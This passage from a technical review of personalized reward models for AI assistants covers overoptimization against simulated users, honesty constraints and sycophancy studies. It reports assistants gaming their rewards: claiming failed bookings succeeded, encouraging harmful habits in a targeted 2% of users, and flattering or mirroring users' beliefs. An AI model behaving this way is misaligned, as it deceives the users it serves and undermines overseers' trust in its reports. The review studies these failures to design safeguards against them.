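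In one study, 34 participants judged suggestions in illustrated everyday scenes and more often preferred the personalized version. They also reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted. In a separate test with simulated users, adding five relevant past interactions to the prompt lowered ratings by 9% compared with the untuned model, while the adapted version's ratings were 17% higher. This conflicts with the advice to rely on examples in the prompt, although real users might have rated the two versions differently.

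*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization) is closer to Ruta's case. Singh and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the choices of 1,500 invented people. Each prompt contains some of one person's past choices, and the model learns through DPO or IPO to favour the answer that person chose in another pair. Like Meta Reward Modeling, FSPO trains a model to infer a person's taste from a few examples, but the result is an assistant that writes answers.

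The invented people had to be consistent for this to work. When a person's description left a choice open, a language model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. Before this step, the simulated choices were about as random as a 66/34 split. Afterwards they were about as random as a 97/3 split, which makes the invented people more consistent than real ones.

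Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people. The participants first chose between pairs of answers, and their choices went into the assistant's prompt. They then compared its answers to 11 new questions with those of another assistant. They preferred the personalized answers to those of the original Llama model 68% of the time, and to those of a version trained to imitate varied answers from the training data 72% of the time. Because the participants judged the answers for themselves, these results avoid the circularity of using a reward model to score its own output. The questions resembled requests for recommendations, for example about travel, and avoided politics and values.

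The result does not show how much of the improvement came from personalization, since training on preferences can make answers better for everyone. In the tests with simulated users, a model that Singh and colleagues list as "IPO", which presumably had no information about the user, beat the original Llama model 72.4% of the time. *FSPO* beat it 82.6% of the time. Most of *FSPO*'s advantage over the original model may therefore not depend on personalization. Showing each participant a second answer, which the same assistant wrote using a stranger's choices, would separate the two effects.

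## Overoptimization against the simulated user

An answer can get a high score from the simulated Ruta because the real Ruta would like it, or because the simulation overrates it. Best-of-*n*, guided decoding and training all select for high scores whatever the cause, so they select for the simulation's errors along with Ruta's tastes.

### How much of the gain is real

Suppose the simulated score of an answer is its real value to Ruta plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and real value, the simulation agrees with Ruta on this share of random pairs of answers:

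$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Agreement of 70% therefore means a correlation of 0.59, and agreement of 60% means 0.31. The answer that best-of-16 returns looks 1.77 standard deviations better than average to the simulation, but its real value rises by only ρ times as much:

| Answers drawn | Gain according to the simulation | Real gain at 70% agreement | Real gain at 60% agreement |
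|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |

The table measures each gain in standard deviations of its own scale. On a common scale, where real value has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 at 70% agreement raises the score by 3 points, of which about 1 is real value and 2 are error.

The real gain from best-of-16 would be only 0.22 at 54% agreement, the level Llama 3.3 70B reached on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. Accounting for mistakes in Ruta's recorded choices raises the estimate. If she picks the wrong answer by accident in 10% of comparisons, a simulation that matches 70% of her recorded choices matches 75% of her settled preferences, and the real gain is 1.25.

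A simulation may predict some users' judgments worse than chance. If it agrees with a user only 45% of the time, best-of-16 sampling makes the answers that user receives 0.28 standard deviations worse, and sampling more answers makes them worse still.

For everyone else in this example, the real gain lags behind the simulated one but never falls. That depends on the bell curves. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived a formula for the real gain that holds for any distribution of scores. For an assistant trained perfectly on a simulated score *r̂* with drift penalty β, it is

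$$\text{real gain} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right)$$

Here *r*\* is the answer's real value, and the covariance and average are over answers from the starting model. The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. With a large β, that factor rises almost linearly with the score, so the gain depends on how well the simulation ranks ordinary answers. With a small β, a few top-scoring answers receive nearly all the weight, so the gain depends on what Ruta thinks of those few. An agreement figure gives little information about them, because most of the pairs used to calculate it are ordinary answers.

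### When more optimization makes answers worse

Raising the simulated score can eventually make answers worse for the real user if the score leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the simulated Ruta has learned to score shorter answers higher. Cutting an answer first removes padding, which the real Ruta welcomes, but later removes the sentence about mixed evidence, which she wanted. If an answer with simulated score *s* is worth 0.6*s* − 0.15*s*² to her, then as the score rises from 1 to 4 in steps of 1, the answer's value to her rises from 0.45 to 0.60, then falls to 0.45 and finally to 0.

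Rare but very large errors have a similar effect. Return to the simulation with 70% agreement, and suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that it overrates so much that the answer beats all others. Ruta finds such answers merely average. Best-of-16 will rarely draw one, but best-of-1,000 will draw at least one 63% of the time:

| Answers drawn | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
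| Real gain | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

A test of agreement would almost certainly miss this fault, since it affects only about one pair in 500.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the drift penalty protects against such errors depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, the paper proves that some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift while being no more useful than the starting model.

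For example, suppose one answer scores 1,000 points above average, and the starting model writes it once in 100,000 attempts. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward. The KL divergence is 0.06, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.006 points. The other 99% of answers keep their relative probabilities, so Ruta gains nothing.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, Kwa and colleagues predict the opposite, that weakening the penalty raises real value without limit, as in the bell-curve example. They examined two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. In one model, they searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would drift by 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

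That makes rare, enormous errors less of a concern in those two models. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of real value in practice, and they did not test per-user models. The missing drawback in the example of short answers is an error that depends on the answer, and such an error can cause harm even without a heavy tail.

### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real and simulated reward diverge. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized an assistant against each small model and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

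The gold score rose at first, then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting assistant, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later (this β is not the drift penalty). If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1 when the KL divergence is 4, or about best-of-150, and the gain falls back to zero at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

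Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also reduced the damage. A larger assistant gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, although the study compared only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the shortfall is regressional Goodhart, the lag that random error causes in the bell-curve example. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if that data includes only cases in which longer answers were better, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

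Direct preference optimization (DPO) is also prone to overoptimization, even though it uses no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

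More recent work adds the number of comparisons to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled optimization as choosing among many possible answers with independent, normally distributed values. They proved that the average real gain Δ cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' real values, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is a possible answer to the new question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit.

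A test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best real gain grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, log *M* itself fitted about as well. Under either fit, each further gain needs many times more data.

All three studies use a language model as the final judge. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out errors in the labels themselves. Their gold model is right by definition, so the setup has no equivalent of Ruta's hurried approval of a letter with the wrong date. Curves based on real users' considered ratings could start to fall earlier.

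### Why one user's simulation is more exposed

A simulation of Ruta starts with far less data than a global reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Methods that learn shared features from other users avoid this limit for those features, but they still have to learn Ruta's individual preferences from Ruta's seven choices.

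If all the answers in her record were possible answers to her new question (*p* = 1), the formula by Aouad and colleagues would support a drift of up to 2.7 nats with seven comparisons, about as much as best-of-40, and 14.5 nats with a million. But an answer about kettles is useless for a question about vitamin D. With *p* = 0.01, the limit for seven comparisons is 0.13 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. The formula is too pessimistic here because it assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other answer and that the developer has no data from other users.

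Optimization is also likely to push the assistant toward kinds of answers that Ruta's record doesn't cover. For example, she chose short, cold answers over long, warm ones five times, which doesn't show whether she would prefer a short, warm answer to a long, cold one. An assistant that can vary length and warmth separately will write whichever combination the weights happen to favour, although Ruta has never compared them.

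Pooling also cancels errors that differ between people. If one user picks a table by accident and another rejects one by accident, a global reward model fitted to both will hardly change. In Ruta's own model, each accident is a seventh of the data. Pooling does not cancel errors that many people share, such as approving a response for its compliment without reading the rest.

A per-user model with only a few weights, however, can go wrong in fewer ways than a large model fitted to the same choices, which is why Cai and colleagues adapt only the weights and keep the base rewards shared. But the base rewards have their own errors, which a user's weights can enlarge. The gold-model experiments do not establish which effect is larger, because none of them fitted a reward model to one person.

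### What assistants have exploited

Meta's experiment with "love" reactions, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used real feedback pooled from many users. The researchers trained three versions of an assistant with a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7), a safety reward (0.3) and the predicted chance of a love reaction, and changed only the weight of the last. They then showed each version to real users on at least a million prompts:

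| Weight of predicted reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness, according to its reward model | – | −4% | −16% |

The most strongly optimized version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

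Real users' reactions kept rising at both levels of optimization, so a plot of reactions alone would have shown no peak. The problem appeared only in the wording of the answers and on the other measures. It occurred even though the reward model's average score had correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate across ten earlier versions of the assistant. None of those versions had been optimized directly for reactions.

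OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI listed several changes that may have contributed, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this addition had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. These ratings also came from real users and were pooled across them. The update had looked good in a trial with a small number of users before its release.

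Researchers have produced much more harmful behaviour with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing users. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The simulated user gave worse ratings when told about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

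In another setting, simulated users described a harmful habit to an assistant acting as a therapist. Most rewarded good advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to continue. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their habit, while giving the others appropriate advice.

A group this small is enough because the assistant can treat its members differently from other users. Suppose encouraging the habit earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest. An assistant that encouraged everyone would average −0.96, so training would remove that behaviour. An assistant that encourages only the 2% earns +1 from them and loses nothing with the others, and personalization gives it the information it needs to tell the two groups apart.

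The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that an assistant can find and exploit a reward for harmful advice even when few users give it. It does not show how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users do so. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models usually did not score much worse than before. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user, but they did not test this.

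An assistant could also exploit smaller weaknesses, such as some judges' tendency to reward any mention of a fact about the user.

### Drift penalties and early stopping

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows as the reward's error increases and as the drift penalty weakens. But the penalty applies to all changes alike, so it restrains the assistant from learning Ruta's real taste for plain prose as much as from learning to flatter her.

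In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It did not give a better gold score for the same amount of drift, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. With both methods, it is hard to decide how much optimization to allow. The simulated score usually keeps rising after the real gain peaks, so it cannot show where the peak is.

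Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For a per-user model, this suggests starting with little optimization and allowing slightly more as the user's record grows. A new user would get an assistant close to the ordinary one, which seems sensible because the developer knows almost nothing about them.

### Ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

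A developer can build several simulations of the same user, each with a different language model or trained on a different part of the record, and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, optimizing the average of *n* reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of 1/√*n*.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between simulations. The following figures extend the example with 70% agreement and best-of-16:

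| Score used to select the answer | Correlation with real value | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| Average of four, all errors independent | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| Average of four, half of the error variance shared | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Average of unlimited simulations, half of the error variance shared | 0.72 | 1.27 |

Simulations of one user are likely to share many errors because they all learn from the same few choices. Every simulation trained on the letter comparison will learn that Ruta approved of the compliment.

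Disagreement between simulations can still serve as a warning. Suppose three of them score a careful paragraph 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and score a joke 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The joke has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0. If the developer subtracts half of the standard deviation from each average, the paragraph scores higher, 0.95 to 0.70. VPL, which infers a distribution over codes for each user, could supply such a discount by scoring an answer with several codes drawn from that distribution.

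The discount discourages answers for which the record offers little evidence, so it addresses the untested regions. It has no effect on errors that all the simulations make confidently. It may also work against people with unusual tastes, since the simulations often disagree about answers those people would like.

### Held-out judges

A judge not used in training avoids the circularity behind the 99.9% self-rated win rate in Rezk and colleagues' test, but it is still a simulation. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator also scored higher with a simulator not used in its training, but people liked it no better than before.

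The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) notes that training an assistant on a language model's verdicts also optimizes it for that model's blind spots. A held-out judge may share those blind spots, so its approval of an answer is weaker evidence than its rejection.

Using the second judge to filter training data can teach the assistant harmful behaviour that the judge is worse at detecting. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to discourage users from making the trip, which the judge had more trouble recognizing as a problem. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training set, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the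 harmful advice but improved the models' results on standard tests.

### Fresh ratings from the user

New comparisons of the assistant's current answers correct the simulation where optimization has taken it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

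$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, while going from three to four adds 0.29β*d*. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same across rounds. The benefit comes entirely from the β term, so fresh ratings reduce the later fall but not the lag from random error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the procedure for four rounds with a small assistant and labels from a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the assistant from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the previous one, because an assistant that had already overoptimized often failed to recover.

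Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions. Ruta will never supply that many, but a developer could study many users together instead of measuring a full curve for her. The developer could randomly assign users different strengths of personalization and ask each user to compare one personalized answer with an ordinary one. With 1,000 users at each strength, the share who prefer the personalized answer would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. That would show where the average gain peaks, and the developer could use a more cautious setting for users with short records.

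Ratings also depend on when the user is asked. In the booking experiment, users would favour the false confirmation if they rated it right after the conversation, but not if they rated it at the airport. Ruta liked hearing that her letter was ready to send, but she would probably answer differently if the assistant asked her again the next day, after parents had written to ask which date was right.

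## Safety and honesty limits on every user's reward

A better simulation would fix some of the failures described so far. If it captured Ruta's considered judgment, it would score an answer that pointed out the wrong date in her letter higher than one that praised the letter. But some users would still choose the praise after thinking it over. A perfect simulation of such a user rewards false comfort, and an assistant trained on it will learn to give it more reliably than one trained on a poor simulation.

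Accuracy doesn't prevent dangerous help either. Someone who wants to lose ten kilos in three weeks may sincerely prefer a 500-calorie diet plan to a warning against it. Other answers harm people outside the conversation. A landlord may prefer a letter that misleads a tenant about her rights, and his reward function doesn't account for the tenant. The developer therefore needs a standard that applies to every user and a rule for combining it with each user's reward.

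### A weighted sum and its weakness

The simplest rule adds a shared score to the user's reward. With *h* for an answer's honesty and *w* for the weight that the developer gives it, the total is

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_u(x,y) + w\,h(x,y)$$

Suppose Ruta shows the assistant another letter with a mistake in it. The simulated Ruta, which learned from her hurried choice, slightly prefers a compliment to a tactful correction. The developer has set *w* to 2:

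| | User's reward | Honesty | Total | Total if the user's reward is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and false | 4 | 0 | 4 | **12** |
| Tactful and true | 3 | 1 | **5** | 11 |

The true answer wins 5 to 4. When the user's reward triples, the false answer wins 12 to 11, although the simulation still ranks every pair of answers the same way. A test of agreement would give the same result for both versions, so the developer could not use it to detect the change.

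In this example, any scale above 2 reverses the outcome. Scales can easily differ that much between users, since consistent choices can make fitted weights grow without limit. The same honesty weight may then be large enough to protect one user but too small for another whose tastes are no stronger.

A developer can prevent this by limiting the user's reward to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. With an honesty weight of 1.5, a fully honest answer then scores at least 1.5 and a fully dishonest one at most 1. A half-truth can still outscore an honest answer. If a misleading answer has an honesty of 0.8, the fully honest answer gains only 0.3 more for honesty, and the user's reward can outweigh that.

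### A constraint with an adjustable multiplier

The developer could instead set a minimum for honesty and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. The assistant then learned to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Their method had no per-user component, but a developer can substitute a user's reward for the shared one. With a minimum average honesty of *c*, training maximizes

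$$\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - c\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the assistant's honesty is below the minimum and falls while honesty is above it. In the example with the letter, the true answer scores higher once λ exceeds 1. If the user's reward triples, λ has to exceed 3, and training raises it that far without any action by the developer.

This works for one user, but a limit on the average across many users can leave some of them unprotected. Suppose the rewards of 98% of users keep their original scale and those of the other 2% are three times as large. The developer uses one multiplier for everyone and requires 95% of answers to be honest. With a multiplier just above 1, the assistant gives 98% of users the true answer. This satisfies the requirement, so training never raises the multiplier to 3, and the remaining 2% always get the false answer. In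 the experiment by Williams and colleagues described in the previous section, an assistant also learned to treat 2% of its users differently from the rest. Setting a separate minimum for each user would protect everyone, but the developer would have to measure honesty and adjust a multiplier for each of them.

### A filter and its detector

A filter removes unacceptable answers first, and the user's reward then ranks the rest. In the example, the filter removes the flattering answer, and the tactful one ranks first whether its score is 3 or 9. Rescaling the user's reward has no effect because the filter never compares honesty with that reward.

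The filter does depend on a detector that recognizes false answers, and best-of-*n* searches for the detector's mistakes. Suppose half of the answers drawn are flattering and false, and the simulated user scores all of these above the true ones. The assistant then returns a false answer whenever at least one gets past the detector. If the detector's misses are independent, that happens this often:

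| Answers drawn | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% of false answers | 19% | 57% | 99% |
| Detector catches 99% of false answers | 2% | 8% | 39% |

If a developer reports only that the detector catches 90% of false answers, readers will have a poor idea of what users receive. Drawing fewer answers helps keep false ones from reaching users. So does combining the filter with an honesty term, which lowers the score of any answer that passes the filter but that the detector rates as doubtful.

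### Letting the user's weights change only the style

The developer can also restrict what a user's parameters affect. A shared model scores the content *s*, and the user's weights apply only to features of style:

$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) + \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi^{\text{style}}_k(x,y)$$

Ruta could then get more or less warmth, brevity and formatting, but none of her weights would apply directly to honesty. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, describe a similar ideal, in which personalization changes how a model communicates but leaves its judgment independent of the user's beliefs.

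Style and content are hard to separate in practice. A large weight on brevity can lead a model to cut the sentence saying that the evidence is mixed, and a large weight on warmth can lead it to leave out an uncomfortable correction. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer made 6.8 percentage points more errors on ordinary questions than the original models. The difference was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 12.1 points when they also expressed emotion. This training changed the tone for everyone, so the result doesn't show what a single user's warmth weight would do, but it is good evidence that a request for warmth can reduce accuracy.

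One possible safeguard is to write the content first, rewrite it in the user's preferred style, and check that every important claim is still there. This takes more computation, and the check again depends on a detector.

### More validation, but sometimes more disagreement

Kelley and Riedl measured how information about a user changes a model's tone and judgment. They drew personality traits and demographic facts at random, had GPT-4o turn them into 500 personas, and added a persona to some prompts without saying how to use it. Nine models answered with and without personas. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers, so the percentages below are a language model's verdicts. They show how often it chose the answer written with a persona, and 50% means no difference:

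| | Personal advice | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More hedging | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| More blame placed on the user | not measured | 50.3% |

The models' tone softened in both settings, but they did not simply agree more. In personal advice, a persona made them more likely to question the user's description of the problem, perhaps because it gave them grounds to do so. On moral judgments, where other people had found the user at fault, the models did not change how they assigned blame.

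In debates, personas made answers more open to the user's position 70.4% of the time. A description of Washington, D.C., of similar length had no such effect, so prompt length alone does not explain the effect. But the judge's instructions defined openness largely as hedging, asking questions and acknowledging the other side. An assistant can do all of these honestly, and Ruta often wants it to.

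Kelley and Riedl also tested whether a model would abandon its position during ten rounds of argument. Giving it the challenger's persona did not significantly increase reversals, but they became more common when the challenger also based each argument on invented personal experiences. This test used only Qwen3 235B, on both sides. On law and philosophy questions with known answers, personas did not systematically make the nine models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer.

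A study with real users' histories found larger effects on agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students, an average of 90 messages each. They added either the chats or a memory profile written from them to ten requests for advice. The requests came from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong:

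| | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's chats (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of sampled answers. For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarized. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's information. If so, a developer could remove some of the sycophancy by rewording the prompt.

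The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models access to the students' chats made no significant difference overall. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, the match was closer by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Since more accurate inferences came with more mirroring here, there is reason to doubt that better simulations will solve the problem.

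### When memory keeps the belief and drops the correction

The students' profiles mostly had nothing to do with the Reddit posts. A profile can do more damage if it contains a false belief about the question itself. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote synthetic conversations in which a user defends a mistaken idea about science, medicine or morals. Later, a model answers a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly without any history but answered with the user's mistake afterwards:

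| What the model receives | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Memory systems reduce a full conversation, including any corrections the assistant made, to a few short statements, mostly about what the user said. Mem0 kept only 1.3 memories per conversation on the moral questions. When the assistant had criticized the user's idea, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, averaged over several models. When the user had also accepted the criticism, sycophancy fell to 6.9%.

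The same mechanism can help when the user's remembered belief is correct. Such beliefs changed 72–87% of the models' wrong answers on morals to right ones. The models appear to follow a stored belief largely regardless of whether it is true. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's replies when extracting memories, or by summarizing the whole conversation. A developer who gives memories to a simulated judge should probably do the same, because a judge that reads only "believes X" may reward answers that assume X.

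*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief should not affect the answer, and reports a median failure rate of 97.8%. This shows that models have a serious weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter it, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If the three answers fail independently, a model that fails 72% of the time on single answers would reach 97.8% by this count.

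Pulipaka and colleagues' test of filters is more useful to a developer. One filter passed on only memories similar enough in meaning to the question. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.6, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. At 0.6, the assistant had almost no memories left to misuse. A language model acting as the filter kept most of the helpful memories but left sycophancy nearly unchanged, probably because a user's mistaken belief about a topic is relevant to questions about it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) accordingly tests whether an agent can update or constrain a memory as well as use or suppress it. Constraining a stored belief could mean telling the model what the user thinks while forbidding it to treat the belief as evidence.

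### Switching personalization off for factual questions

A filter can also act on the model's internal activity. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, trained a small classifier to read this activity and estimate the risk that a user's history is distorting a factual answer. Above a set risk, their method removes the history's influence. A second version does this too, but at lower risk it only nudges the model towards or away from the history. These are the accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B and passages retrieved from the user's past chats:

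| | Questions about the user | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Influence removed when risk is high | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Influence removed when risk is high, nudged otherwise | 34.8% | 80.4% |

The experiment overstates both the problem and how well the classifier fixes it. Sun and colleagues chose factual questions that resembled each user's history but were unrelated to it, and the prompt told the model to answer from the chat history. An assistant that followed this instruction would do badly on such questions. The classifier's task was also easy, because the factual questions and the questions about users came from different datasets, and it may have learned to tell the datasets apart. It is unclear how the classifier would handle a question like Ruta's "Is my letter ready to send?", which is about her letter but also about a fact, the letter's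 date.

In another experiment, small language models acted as students and learned facts from larger models acting as teachers. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teachers were personalized. But the ordinary teachers were instructed to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalized ones to answer concisely from the chat history, so some of the drop may come from the shorter explanations.

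### Who sets the limits

All of these methods require someone to define the shared standard. In *Personalisation within Bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose dividing this responsibility into three tiers. Governments would set restrictions that no company or user can remove, companies would add restrictions and requirements for each product, and users would adapt the assistant within those limits. Applied to rewards, the first two tiers filter or constrain the answers, and the user's reward ranks the rest.

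The two largest developers both publish rules that let users change some of an assistant's behavior but not all of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, lets businesses and users change many of the defaults, but it also contains rules that nobody can override. An assistant may adapt its tone, but the facts in an answer should not depend on what the user seems to want to hear. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets users ask for changes such as blunt feedback or crude language. It also sets a short list of constraints that no instruction can lift and a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies.

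These rules mainly cover users' explicit requests. A reward fitted to a user's choices can change the same behaviour without any request, and even against the user's written instructions, as in Ruta's case. To enforce its rules, a developer would have to test how each personalized assistant behaves as well as which instructions it accepts.

Critics object that universal limits impose one group's values on everyone. The objection is strongest against filters, because no user's reward can outweigh them. This protects honesty when rewards are rescaled, but it also leaves people with minority views no way to influence the result. A detector trained on pooled judgments will have the same bias towards the majority as a global reward model.

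The research on sycophancy has this difficulty too. Jain and colleagues used Reddit's verdict as the standard for who was in the wrong. If a user's community has different expectations of relatives, an answer about a family quarrel that respects her values could be counted as sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues took their moral questions from a dataset that left out controversial norms, which reduces the problem but also excludes the cases where people most need a rule. Models may also apply a common limit unevenly. Sun and colleagues cite Vijjini et al. (2025), who found that personalization changed the balance between safety and usefulness differently for different demographic groups.

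The objection is much weaker for facts. Whether the weekday in Ruta's letter matches the date doesn't depend on anyone's culture. *OP-Bench* separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about values. A developer could similarly filter out false statements and serious harm while leaving most questions of value to the user's reward. People would still disagree about what counts as serious harm. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues leave part of that decision to governments, so an assistant in a country that bans information about contraception would have to withhold that information.

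### When the safe answer depends on the user

Applying the same limit to every user can also be unsafe. Ruta once asked whether magnesium helps with leg cramps. "Yes, take it daily" is a poorly supported answer, though an ordinary supplement carries little risk for most people. The same answer is hazardous for someone with severe kidney disease, who may be unable to clear the excess magnesium, which can build up to a dangerous level.

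The shared standard therefore needs some facts about the user, even though it should ignore what the user would like to hear. If *f<sub>u</sub>* stands for those facts, the choice becomes

$$\max_y\; r_u(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{harm}(x,y,f_u) \le c$$

The limit *c* is the same for everyone, but the harm an answer could do depends on *f<sub>u</sub>*. The user's fitted weights appear only in *r<sub>u</sub>*, so a strong preference for short, confident answers cannot loosen the limit.

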